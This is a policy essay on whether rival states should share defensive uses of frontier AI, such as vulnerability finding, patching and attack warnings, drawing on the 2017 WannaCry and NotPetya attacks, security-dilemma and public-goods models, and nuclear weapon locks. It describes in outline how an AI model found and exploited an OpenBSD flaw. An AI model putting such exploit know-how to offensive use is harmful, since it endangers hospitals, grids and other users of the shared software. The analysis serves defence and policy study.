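# Shared arrangements between rival states for defensive uses of advanced AI

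## What sharing AI defences between rivals would mean

In a shared defensive arrangement, rival states agree to exchange or jointly use AI tools, findings or warnings that protect their systems. The rivals that matter most are the United States and China. Their laboratories build and run most of the leading models, Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI. The arrangement would cover defensive uses of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A use is defensive if it prevents, detects or repairs harm to one's own systems or people. A typical case is finding and fixing flaws in the software that runs power grids, banks and hospitals.

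Under a shared defensive arrangement, each party would help the other become harder to harm. In arms control, the more familiar kind of agreement between adversaries, the parties instead limit what they may build or deploy. The main obstacle to sharing defences is dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve both defence and attack. This is clearest in computer security.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

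*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical equipment. A model built by the researchers' employer, the AI company Anthropic, found the flaw after 27 years. Computers on the internet send data in numbered pieces, and the receiving machine reports which pieces have arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has let the receiving machine report whole ranges of pieces, so that the sender needs to repeat only the missing ones. The code that handled these reports checked that the end of a range was plausible but never checked the start. An attacker could set the start to a number about two billion away from any real one. The arithmetic then wrapped around, and the same number counted as both too low and too high. Because of a second bug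 in the same code, the system then tried to write to memory that was not there, and crashed.

A flaw like this, which an attacker can use, is a vulnerability. Until Anthropic reported it, it was a zero-day, meaning that OpenBSD's maintainers did not know about it and had no fix. A program that sends the doctored report and crashes the machine is an exploit. The corrected code the maintainers have since issued is a patch.

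A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and it also reveals the flaw to attackers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) compares a patch to a roadmap, because an attacker can check the old code against the new, find the change and work backwards to the flaw. The danger is greatest for industrial control systems and medical devices, whose owners can often install patches only during fixed maintenance windows.

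Attackers and defenders can use the same AI model because most of their work is the same. Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where the program might fail, ran it to test the guess, and returned either nothing or a bug report with a demonstration exploit and the steps to reproduce it. A defender needs the exploit to confirm that the flaw is real, and an attacker needs it to break in. Their tasks differ only after that, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker picks a target.

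In March 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Its next model closed that gap within a month, although Carlini and colleagues say that the company had not trained it to exploit vulnerabilities. That ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which also make a model better at repair. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that governments therefore risk slowing their own defenders if they restrict such tools too broadly. They add that defenders such as hospitals and power companies, unlike attackers, need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they can adopt it. The field has no standard way of giving that assurance.

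### Which uses count as defence

Software repair can go beyond patching single flaws. Researchers have suggested using AI to rewrite large bodies of old code in safer form. Intrusion detection assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network. A model can help by analysing the traces that malicious programs leave when they run, and researchers already test models on this skill.

Protecting critical infrastructure draws on both. The term covers systems whose failure would endanger many people, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and telecommunications. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein reports AI scientist Dan Hendrycks's view that operators often leave such systems without updates for years, because changing one part may break its connection with another or set off a chain of failures. Once someone finds a flaw in a water plant's software,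 therefore, someone must still work out how to repair or shield the plant while it keeps running.

A fourth use, outside computing, is to improve the detection of pathogens and the development of vaccines and drugs. Bengio and colleagues count this among the main protections against engineered disease, along with wider surveillance for new infections. Dual use is a problem here too, since many biological AI tools that help medical research could also help someone design a weapon.

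The last use is warning of attacks, which includes telling another government who probably did not carry one out. Chan gives the example of a criminal or terrorist group that attacks one country and makes it look like the work of another. A communication line between Washington and Beijing would let each side check where an attack came from before retaliating.

Most of the practical argument concerns software. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a spring 2026 analysis in the American law and policy journal Just Security, explains that this is because when AI finds software flaws, defenders can repair them at scale almost as readily as attackers can exploit them. With other dangers, protecting people may take much longer than causing harm, so a scheme that works for software may not work for them.

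### Why rivals share the exposure

Rival states run much of the same software. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, a free library for encoding and decoding it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a programme to repair such software, refers to a "shared cyberattack surface". Two attacks in 2017 showed how much damage one common flaw can do in rival states.

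Both began with a vulnerability in an old Microsoft Windows component that lets computers on a network share files. According to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), the US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the vulnerability, built an exploit called EternalBlue, and kept the matter secret for five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Microsoft, which had reportedly received a tip, had already released a patch for newer versions of Windows.

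WannaCry followed on 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch. It was a self-spreading program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. *WannaCry (2017)*, an entry in a legal database kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, reports more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, including 34 with infected and locked machines, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments. Losses worldwide came to about $4 billion.

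The attack also hit China. AFP's *Ransomware hits 'hundreds of thousands' of China PCs* (2017) cites the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, which counted infections at 29,372 institutions within two days, including government offices, hospitals and more than 4,000 universities and research bodies. The state oil company PetroChina disconnected its petrol stations from their network for 12 hours and took cash. In Russia, the attack hit the Interior Ministry. The White House (2017) attributed the attack to North Korea that December, and the president's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, said that "people in Russia, people in China took this one badly". In his account, how badly a country suffered depended on the quality of its defences and had little to do with the attacker's intentions.

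NotPetya, in June 2017, had a narrower target. The attackers hid it in an update to tax software that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used. It combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a tool that reads passwords from a computer's memory, so it could spread even to machines with the Windows patch. It looked like ransomware, but victims could never recover their data. Ukraine, the United States and Britain attributed it to Russia. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)* places 80 per cent of the affected systems in Ukraine, yet much of the recorded cost fell elsewhere. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost the use of 17 of its 76 ports, rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put its costs at $250 million to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck lost $870 million and the delivery company FedEx $400 million. A White House assessment put the total at $10 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani,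 Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption also spread along supply chains to the customers of the affected companies, multiplying the initial fall in profits fourfold.

NotPetya also spread back to Russia, where it infected the state energy companies Rosneft and Gazprom. *These Are the Known Targets in the Petya Ransomware Attack So Far* (Fortune, 2017) adds the steelmaker Evraz, some banks, and the consumer lender Home Credit, which closed all its Russian branches. But Rosneft and Evraz both said that production continued, and the Russian government cited the infected Russian computers as grounds for denying responsibility (Fortune, 2018). The episode shows that such a weapon can reach its sender's own economy, but not that the sender regretted the attack.

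The history of EternalBlue offers evidence both for and against a shared arrangement. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw at once, owners of Windows machines everywhere would have had years to install a repair, and American companies might have escaped large losses. But the agency kept quiet because everyone ran Windows, and a flaw that exposes both sides also gives each side a way into the other's computers. A repair also does little good if nobody installs it. Every infected English health organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows, even though the health service's digital agency had sent out critical alerts in March and April.

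### Why the question became pressing in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would withhold its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under a restricted-access programme, the company gave it only to approved defenders, which were selected technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could make repairs before others had comparable tools. Just Security pointed out that Chinese and Russian companies would get no such head start, and that the head start would be temporary, since Chinese developers had repeatedly caught up with American models within months. A private company's choice of defenders had thus become a matter between states. Anthropic saw the new capabilities as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep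 a decisive lead, which is an argument against sharing them with Beijing.

### Five things that could be shared

"Sharing AI defences" can mean anything from a telephone call to the transfer of a model, and the risks differ accordingly.

Warnings transfer the least. One government tells another that an attack is spreading or that a certain group has tried to misuse a model. Chan proposes that the United States and China exchange the second kind of information. Warnings can still be very useful. American officials first heard of WannaCry from partners in the Asia-Pacific region and then from Europe, and they said that only those partnerships gave the country time to prepare. Bossert admitted that they were also lucky, because a security researcher found a way to switch the program off the same evening. These warnings also came from partners, who are more likely than rivals to send them.

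A finding is a report of a particular vulnerability. Until a patch exists, such a report is close to a weapon, so who receives reports matters more than how many there are. Anthropic checks serious findings, sends them privately to the software's maker, and publishes details within 135 days of sending them. In the meantime, it publishes a cryptographic hash of some reports, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing of the contents but lets the company prove later what it knew and when. Rival governments could use the same method to show each other that they held a finding without handing it over.

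Software patches already reach rival states without a treaty. When an American company uses a restricted model to repair Linux, operators of Chinese and Russian servers can install the patch too. They can also study it to find the flaw it fixes, and so can criminals. This benefit doesn't extend to software that only one side uses, such as a domestic control system for power stations, because foreign defenders have no reason to inspect it.

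Supervised use means a rival's defenders send their requests to a model that stays on its developer's computers, where the developer can monitor and block them. Anthropic has moved in this direction for vetted security professionals, with three tiers of access since October 2026. Between rivals, the developer would be lending a tool that can be used to attack, and the user would be showing a foreign company the weak points in its code.

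Handing over the model itself removes that supervision. The giver cannot take it back, and the recipient can run it in private, copy it and alter it. Any state can already do the same with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can use such a model offline and outside any oversight.

### Feasibility, form and exclusion

Rivals could share any of this only if each government believed that it gained more from the other's safety than it lost in chances to spy or attack, and that the other would not turn the help into a weapon. The NSA's five years of silence suggest how much a government can value the chance to spy or attack.

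The form of an arrangement, meaning what is shared and through which channel, is a separate matter. Governments that would never exchange models might still exchange warnings. The channel could be ministries, companies, or the computer emergency response teams (CERTs) that handle security incidents for a country or an organisation.

The third question is exclusion, which arises even without an agreement. A major power without the best defensive tools may stay exposed, build its own, copy someone else's or bargain for access. Just Security expected the Mythos decision to push China both to race faster and to negotiate. If the excluded power stays exposed, the infections of 2017 give its rivals some reason to care, because their own companies may depend on the ports, suppliers and banks that fail there.

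## What theory says about helping a rival defend itself

Most of the theory on whether a state should help a rival become safer predates the internet. It begins with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the account that later writers build on. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each must judge the others partly by what they are able to do. Some protective measures, such as bars on a house's windows, don't threaten the neighbours. But the navy Britain needed to keep its sea lanes open could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

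Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether defence has the advantage. It does if a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar spent on protection, and if waiting to be attacked is better than striking first. The second is whether defence can be told apart from attack, that is, whether the weapons that protect a state also allow it to invade.

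Together these conditions produce four worlds. Where attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence, even contented states have to arm like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close to this, because its leaders believed that attack was the stronger form of war. Where defence has the advantage but looks like attack, as in most of history, states can usually find policies that do not threaten one another. Where attack has the advantage but looks different from defence, aggression remains possible, but other states can see an aggressor preparing. The world is safest when defence is both stronger and recognisable, because each state can then protect itself without frightening the rest.

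### Applying the tests to AI defences

Jervis was writing about forts, tanks and missiles, but both tests carry over to the things that rivals might share.

A software patch is both defensive and cheap. It fits Jervis's idea of a purely defensive weapon, which can keep an enemy out but cannot enter enemy territory. Installing a patch closes a hole in one machine and gives its owner no way into any other. It is cheap because one team writes it and everyone else copies it. Its weak point is the delay before owners install it.

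Telling a rival about a software flaw that nobody has yet repaired could help it attack as well as defend. Jervis observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and zero-day exploits, which use such flaws, depend on surprise. They can also be developed quickly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, examined exploits that human specialists wrote between 2002 and 2016. Half took 22 days or less to develop once the specialists had found the flaw. If the finder reports the flaw to the software's maker first, however, the rival receives a patch rather than a description of the flaw.

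Supervised use of a model falls in between. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. A developer that let a rival's defenders use its model could similarly limit them to examining code they run themselves and block requests for working exploits. But these limits restrict only access, and the model itself is still capable of attack. They also do little when software is widely used, because permission to inspect one's own Linux servers is in effect permission to inspect everyone's.

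The model itself entirely fails the test of distinguishability, because once a rival has the weights (the model's parameters), outsiders cannot tell whether the rival intends to repair the flaws it finds or exploit them. How dangerous this is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage when both sides have such a tool.

### Whether a safer rival is a bolder one

Even a pure defence can help an aggressor. Jervis points out that criminals also wear bulletproof vests. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would change their foreign policies once German forts made it impossible for France to enter Germany. When Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, it depended on anti-aircraft weapons, which seem as defensive as any weapon can be, to cover the battlefield. Jervis even counts defending cities against nuclear attack as offensive. Neither side dares to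 attack while neither can protect its cities, so a state that found a way to shield its own could threaten the other without fear of retaliation.

The same could happen with computers. A government that believed its power grid and banks were safe from intrusion could attack another country's with less fear of retaliation in kind. Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou have modelled the related choice of whether to assist a new nuclear power.

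Jervis's discussion of vulnerability helps to show when this objection is serious. He thinks cooperation is easiest when a state would suffer little if the other side cheated but a great deal if cooperation collapsed. Repairing software that both sides use comes close to meeting these conditions. The repairs limit the damage either country would suffer from a single betrayal, while trade and nuclear weapons still leave both exposed to a general breakdown. The objection is more serious if the repairs protect only one side, for instance because its grid runs on modern equipment that can take them and the other's does not. It also matters more to the side with the stronger attacking force, which loses more when both countries repair the same flaws.

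### When a rival's carelessness is expensive

In the arguments so far, a state gains from its rival's safety only because a safer rival may be calmer. The 2017 attacks suggest a more direct gain, since infections spread between countries whether or not they were on good terms. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this kind of problem, starting with airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags arriving from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta, which reached the aircraft in London via Frankfurt.

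In the model, two parties, here two states, each face a possible loss L. A state that has not invested in protection suffers the loss through its own systems with probability p. If its rival has not invested, the loss can also come from the rival's systems, with probability q. Protection costs c and removes the risk from a state's own systems, but not the risk from its rival's.

If the rival invests, a state that also invests pays c, and one that does not can expect to lose pL. It therefore invests if c < pL.

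If the rival does not invest, a state that invests pays c and still expects to lose qL, while a state that does not invest expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. The factor (1 − p) appears because the model counts only one loss even when both dangers strike. The state therefore invests only if c < p(1 − q)L. This threshold is lower because protection is worth less to a state that may suffer the same loss anyway.

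For illustration, suppose L = 100, p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and c = 15. A state will pay up to 20 for protection if its rival is protected, but only up to 10 if its rival is not. The actual cost, 15, lies between the two. The table shows each state's expected cost, with the first state's cost listed first in each pair.

| | Rival invests | Rival does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| First state invests | 15, 15 | 65, 20 |
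| First state does not invest | 20, 65 | 60, 60 |

Each state does best by doing what the other does, so there are two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. In one, both protect themselves at a cost of 15 each. In the other, neither does, and each expects to lose 60. Two governments can be stuck in the second even though both would prefer the first.

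If the first state pays 7 towards its rival's protection, the rival's cost falls to 8. That is below the lower threshold of 10, so the rival invests regardless of what the first state does. The first state then has reason to invest as well, since its own cost of 15 is below the upper threshold of 20. It spends 22 and avoids an expected loss of 60, so it is 38 better off. In Kunreuther and Heal's paper, a government pays such subsidies to private parties. A state has its own motive to subsidize a rival's protection, because it suffers the contagion if the rival is unprotected. Giving the rival an AI tool that makes repairs cheaper would be a subsidy in kind.

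With these figures, a believable assurance would work as well as money, since each state wants to protect itself if the other does. If protection cost 30, assurances would fail because each state would prefer to stay unprotected even if its rival were protected. Yet both would be better off paying 30 than losing 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a worse result for both.

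The example also assumes high contagion. Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks sets q no higher than p, because a machine must catch a virus before it can pass it on. If q falls to 0.2, the lower threshold rises from 10 to 16. A state facing a cost of 15 would then invest whatever its rival did, and a subsidy would be wasted. But one infected computer can reach all the others, so the threshold falls with each additional unprotected neighbour. With two such neighbours it is 12.8, so the bad equilibrium is possible again at a cost of 15, and with a great many it approaches zero. The argument for helping others is therefore stronger in a world of many connected countries than in the two-state version.

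Most of the remedies that work for companies are unavailable here, since nobody can fine a great power or make it pay damages. An association might carry over, however. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade body could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that do not. The equivalent would be a group of states or companies that made basic security a condition of connecting to their networks. A later paper, *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), gives conditions under which such a change by some parties can lead the rest to follow.

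### Weakest links and best shots

The value of such help depends on how different countries' efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes two alternatives to economists' usual assumption that contributions simply add up. Everyone gets only as much of a weakest-link good as the smallest contributor provides, and as much of a best-shot good as the largest provides. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer systems and illustrates it with city walls. A city's safety depends on the lowest point if it has one wall of uneven height, but on the highest wall if it has several, one behind another.

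Interbank payments are close to a weakest-link good, because a bank that connects to many others can give an intruder a route into them or fail to settle its debts. Container shipping is another example, since the 2017 cyberattack on Maersk also disrupted its customers. So is the surveillance of infectious disease, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to the rest. Finding flaws in Linux is a best-shot good, because one competent search can lead to a patch for everybody. So is developing a vaccine, provided that others can obtain it. A national power grid that runs on its own control software fits neither category, since its safety has little effect on anyone abroad.

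Varian shows that with a best-shot good, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. This requires no treaty, and Beijing has little reason to pay for American repairs to Linux. With a weakest-link good, the least motivated party sets the level of effort for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more. Helping that party makes everyone safer, even if it is a rival.

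Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people in a laboratory contribute to shared goods one after another. As theory predicted, free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. In Varian's analysis, taking turns helps because two parties reach the best of the available weakest-link equilibria if one moves first and the other can see what it has done. A state that openly secures its own payment system could thus lead its rival to do the same, but only if the rival can verify the work. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that, in a milder form of the weakest-link case, countries can design institutional arrangements that leave all of them better off and need no outside enforcement.

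In software security, finding a flaw and writing the patch is a best-shot problem, while getting the patch installed everywhere is closer to a weakest-link problem. An arrangement that covered only discovery might therefore fund work that one power would do anyway. Helping hospitals and banks install patches may achieve more. That work is slower and less glamorous, but it does not require anyone to hand over a frontier model.

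### What a state gives up

None of these models includes the loss to a state when it has a flaw repaired and can no longer exploit it. The size of that loss depends partly on how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret. If others were about to find it, the state gives up little by disclosing it. Researchers call the independent discovery of an already known flaw "rediscovery", and the best-known estimates of how often it happens date from 2017.

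Ablon and Bogart obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, over half of them still unknown to the public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. They collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted how often two parties had reported the same one. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

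These are corrected figures. The original version, from July 2017, gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically. In that version, Herr and colleagues also used a thought experiment about intelligence agencies to suggest that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They removed the thought experiment from the October revision.

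The two estimates support different policies. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on how American agencies decide whether to disclose flaws, argued that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last a long time, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. Herr told the news site CyberScoop that a rediscovery rate as high as his team's estimate meant keeping fewer flaws secret, or at least reviewing each one more strictly.

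Much of the gap comes from what each team measured. Ablon and Bogart tracked flaws that professionals had chosen because they could exploit them, and suggest that these professionals look for different flaws, using different methods, than people who report bugs. Herr and colleagues tracked flaws that people were already reporting, often for a reward, in some of the most closely examined software in the world. Neither team could measure the overlap between two governments' secret stocks, the figure that matters most between rivals, because a flaw that a foreign agency found and kept secret would appear in neither count. The Shadow Brokers' leak provides a little evidence about this overlap. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already discovered one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, but they warn against reading much into that 20 per cent because outsiders do not know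 what share of the NSA's stock leaked.

Whether a government gains by keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely its rival is to find the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit gives the government intelligence worth 40 units a year, and that the government would lose 1,000 units if its rival found the flaw. If the chance of rediscovery is 3 per cent a year, the expected annual loss is 30 units, so the government gains by keeping the flaw secret. If the chance is 5.7 per cent, the expected loss is 57 units, so the government does better to have the flaw repaired. The break-even rate is 4 per cent, which is within the range of 1 to 9 per cent that researchers had reported before 2017.

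Even the RAND data can support either choice, depending on how often a government reviews its stock. Over 90 days the typical rediscovery rate was only 0.87 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 8.7, while a quarter's intelligence is worth about 10. A government that reviewed its stock every three months might therefore keep a flaw secret that it would disclose under a yearly review. The example also treats every rediscovery as hostile. The outsiders in the RAND data had made their discoveries public, which usually leads to a patch and does the victim far less harm than the 1,000 assumed here. The relevant figure is the chance that the rival finds the flaw before anyone else reports it, which no one has measured.

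### If AI finds flaws faster

Both data sets end before language models could find serious flaws, so neither shows how AI affects the rate. There are reasons to expect it to rise. Anthropic's model found the OpenBSD flaw that people had missed for decades. Attackers are also searching with AI, and Bengio and colleagues note evidence from AI companies that state-associated groups use such tools in their operations. If overlap was low in the RAND data because people searched in different ways, it may also grow when many of them use similar models.

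A higher rate makes secrecy less attractive. The rival is more likely to find the flaw, and so are defenders, which would probably shorten the exploit's useful life. In the example, doubling the 5.7 per cent rate raises the expected loss to 114 a year, while the intelligence is worth at most 40. A government in that position gives up little by telling the software's maker about the flaw.

But AI may also make new software flaws easier to find. A government could then replace a lost exploit quickly, so it would lose less by sharing one with a rival, but each repair would also protect less. Ablon and Bogart argue that a single repair does little for any software with many flaws, because an attacker who loses one can usually find another. Repairing a flaw matters most when the code has few others left.

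Giving a rival an AI tool that finds software flaws is a larger concession than telling it about a particular flaw, because the rival could search its own systems for every flaw, including those the giver was using, and the giver would not know which exploits it was about to lose. The rival could lose exploits too. If it reported the flaws it found in software that both states use, the patches would also close holes that its own agencies had been keeping for use against the giver.

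Whether attack or defence gains overall may depend on how much both sides have already invested. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasion and of attacks on software flaws. They found that when both sides increase their investment together, the increase favours attack at low levels of investment and defence at high ones.

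Better tools for both attackers and defenders can make software less secure before they make it more secure. Suppose that each side searches independently for a certain flaw, and that defenders repair it if they find it. If each side has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that only the attackers find it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. If both chances rise to 50 per cent, that figure rises to 25 per cent. If both reach 90 per cent, it falls back to 9 per cent, because the defenders now miss very little. The danger is greatest when attackers have much better tools than defenders. If attackers find 90 per cent of flaws and defenders only 10 per cent, 81 per cent of flaws are found only by attackers. A country without good defensive tools could be in this position if its attackers have obtained good models elsewhere.

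Varian adds an attacker to his model and compares each side's cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to do its utmost and still faces attack. An AI model that halved the cost of effort on both sides would leave that comparison unchanged. Supervised access could shift it in the defender's favour, but only if it lowered the cost of repair without doing the same for attack.

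### What the models leave out

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, each side cares only about its own losses, but rivals may also care about who gains more. In the example above, the subsidy saves the first state 38 and saves the rival 52, by cutting the rival's expected cost from 60 to 8. A government that counted each unit of its rival's gain as 0.73 or more of a loss to itself would refuse to pay, even though refusing leaves it worse off in absolute terms. The subsidy would also stop being worthwhile if securing the rival's systems closed off spying worth more than 38.

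That model assumes that the rival is careless but never attacks, and that the probabilities p and q stay fixed whatever anyone does. But real attackers choose their targets, as Kunreuther and Heal acknowledge in the case of terrorism. If Chinese banks became harder to rob, criminals might turn to American ones, so helping a rival could increase the danger at home. The model also treats the parties as risk-neutral, meaning that they consider a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 equal to a certain loss of 1. A government might well pay more than the expected loss to rule out a long blackout, in which case the model understates the value of protecting critical infrastructure.

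All these models also treat a state as a single decision-maker. In practice, an agency gets the intelligence from an exploit, while hospitals, companies and their customers bear the losses if a rival finds the same flaw. An agency that weighs only its own gains and losses will keep secrets that the country would be better off disclosing. AI companies complicate this further, because they own the tools and may decide who gets access before any government has chosen a policy.

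In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. They argue that good conduct today may prove little, because a far stronger America would face fewer constraints and because its leaders and their aims can change. In their formal model, a signal that would be credible from a state with fixed intentions can fail when it comes from a state whose intentions may change. They still think reassurance is feasible when rivals are unsure what the United States can do or wants to do, because the United States then only has to lower their fear enough to keep them from starting a war.

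One of their suggestions is that a state could take steps that make the threat hard or impossible for it to carry out. Giving a rival defences that it controls itself is a modest step in that direction. By this standard, the order of preference from Jervis's tests partly reverses. Supervised access is safer for the giver than handing over a model, but it reassures the receiver less because the developer can end it in a day. A patch does better on both counts, because it gives the rival nothing to attack with and stays on the rival's servers after an election or a quarrel.

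## Sharing nuclear safety technology with adversaries

A state can also make itself safer by helping a rival keep control of its weapons. The United States has had to decide several times whether to help rivals with the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It described the lock to the Soviet Union less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Twenty years later it refused China's request for help with one, although it was on far better terms with China than it had been with the Soviet Union.

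### From the coded switch to Category F

A crew has to arm a nuclear weapon electrically before it can explode. The simplest permissive action link is a switch that keeps the arming circuit broken. The order to use the weapon comes with a code, which the crew enters on a controller connected to the weapon. The correct code closes the switch so the crew can arm the weapon. Without the code, neither a thief nor a soldier acting without orders can arm it.

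The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference site, lists the American versions of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The earliest was a mechanical combination lock. Category A was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, and Category B let a bomber's crew enter the code from the aircraft. Category C had six digits and shut down after a few wrong tries. Category D did the same but accepted more than one code.

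The limit on wrong tries matters more than the extra digits. A thief who needs ten seconds for each try can work through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. If the lock shuts down after ten wrong tries, the thief's chance of opening it falls to one in 1,000, or one in 100,000 with a six-digit code.

Category F locks have a twelve-digit code and are built into the weapon, so an intruder would have to take the warhead apart to bypass them. To prevent accidents, sensors block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the expected sequence of free fall, acceleration, temperature and pressure on its way to the target. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) also covers explosives that are hard to set off by accident and plutonium cores that resist fire.

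The simple switch is easier for a government to share than the built-in lock. An engineer can understand the switch from a short description and design one for any weapon. The design of a built-in lock depends on the warhead around it, so an American adviser would need to know how the other country's warhead works, and could hardly explain the American solution without revealing something about American warheads.

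### Why lock an enemy's weapons

If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders, Americans would have died, and Washington might have retaliated as if Moscow had ordered the attack. Moscow could also have mistaken an accidental explosion on Soviet soil for an American strike. A lock on a Soviet weapon therefore protected Americans too, without giving the Soviet Union a new means of attack.

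Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996), military officers on a fellowship at Harvard, argued in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* that help with nuclear weapon safety should be a regular option of American policy. They proposed it only for states that had already acquired nuclear weapons despite other policies to stop them. The United States had learned about weapon safety partly through near-disasters. By their account, an aircraft crash in North Carolina triggered five of the six devices needed for a nuclear explosion. With American help, a new nuclear state could learn the same lessons without similar accidents. The officers traced the practice to President Kennedy's fear of accidental war, and counted Britain, France and the Soviet Union among the states the United States had already helped.

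They also expected objections that help might seem to reward states for acquiring the bomb, break treaties or give away American secrets. Another objection is strategic. A government that trusts its locks can hand weapons to more units and keep more of them ready to fire, so safer weapons may also be more usable. This resembles Jervis's point about criminals in bulletproof vests, but a lock does not protect its owner from retaliation. In that respect, sharing locks is much less threatening than sharing missile defence.

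### Four American decisions

The United States has a mixed record of offering adversaries locks for their nuclear weapons, even though such locks could make it safer. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | Earlier work between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
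| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Very little | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Visits, but few joint projects | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

Ding attributes the pattern to the technology's complexity. A state can share a simple device by describing it, but sharing a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Weapons scientists from the two countries then have to spend time with each other, which risks giving away secrets. They can do this only if they have come to trust one another through earlier technical work.

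Sharing the idea with the Soviet Union required almost no contact. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the general counsel of the US Defense Department, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan, which Soviet officials could read. They learned from it that the locks were practical and that the Americans were fitting them to their own weapons. Soviet engineers could work out the rest without showing anyone a warhead.

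#### China

In 1982, Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with permissive action links. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that the Department of Energy refused because it said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

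The legal argument was weak. The treaty forbids nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons or control of them, and from helping non-nuclear states make them. It defines a nuclear state as any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which China did in 1964.

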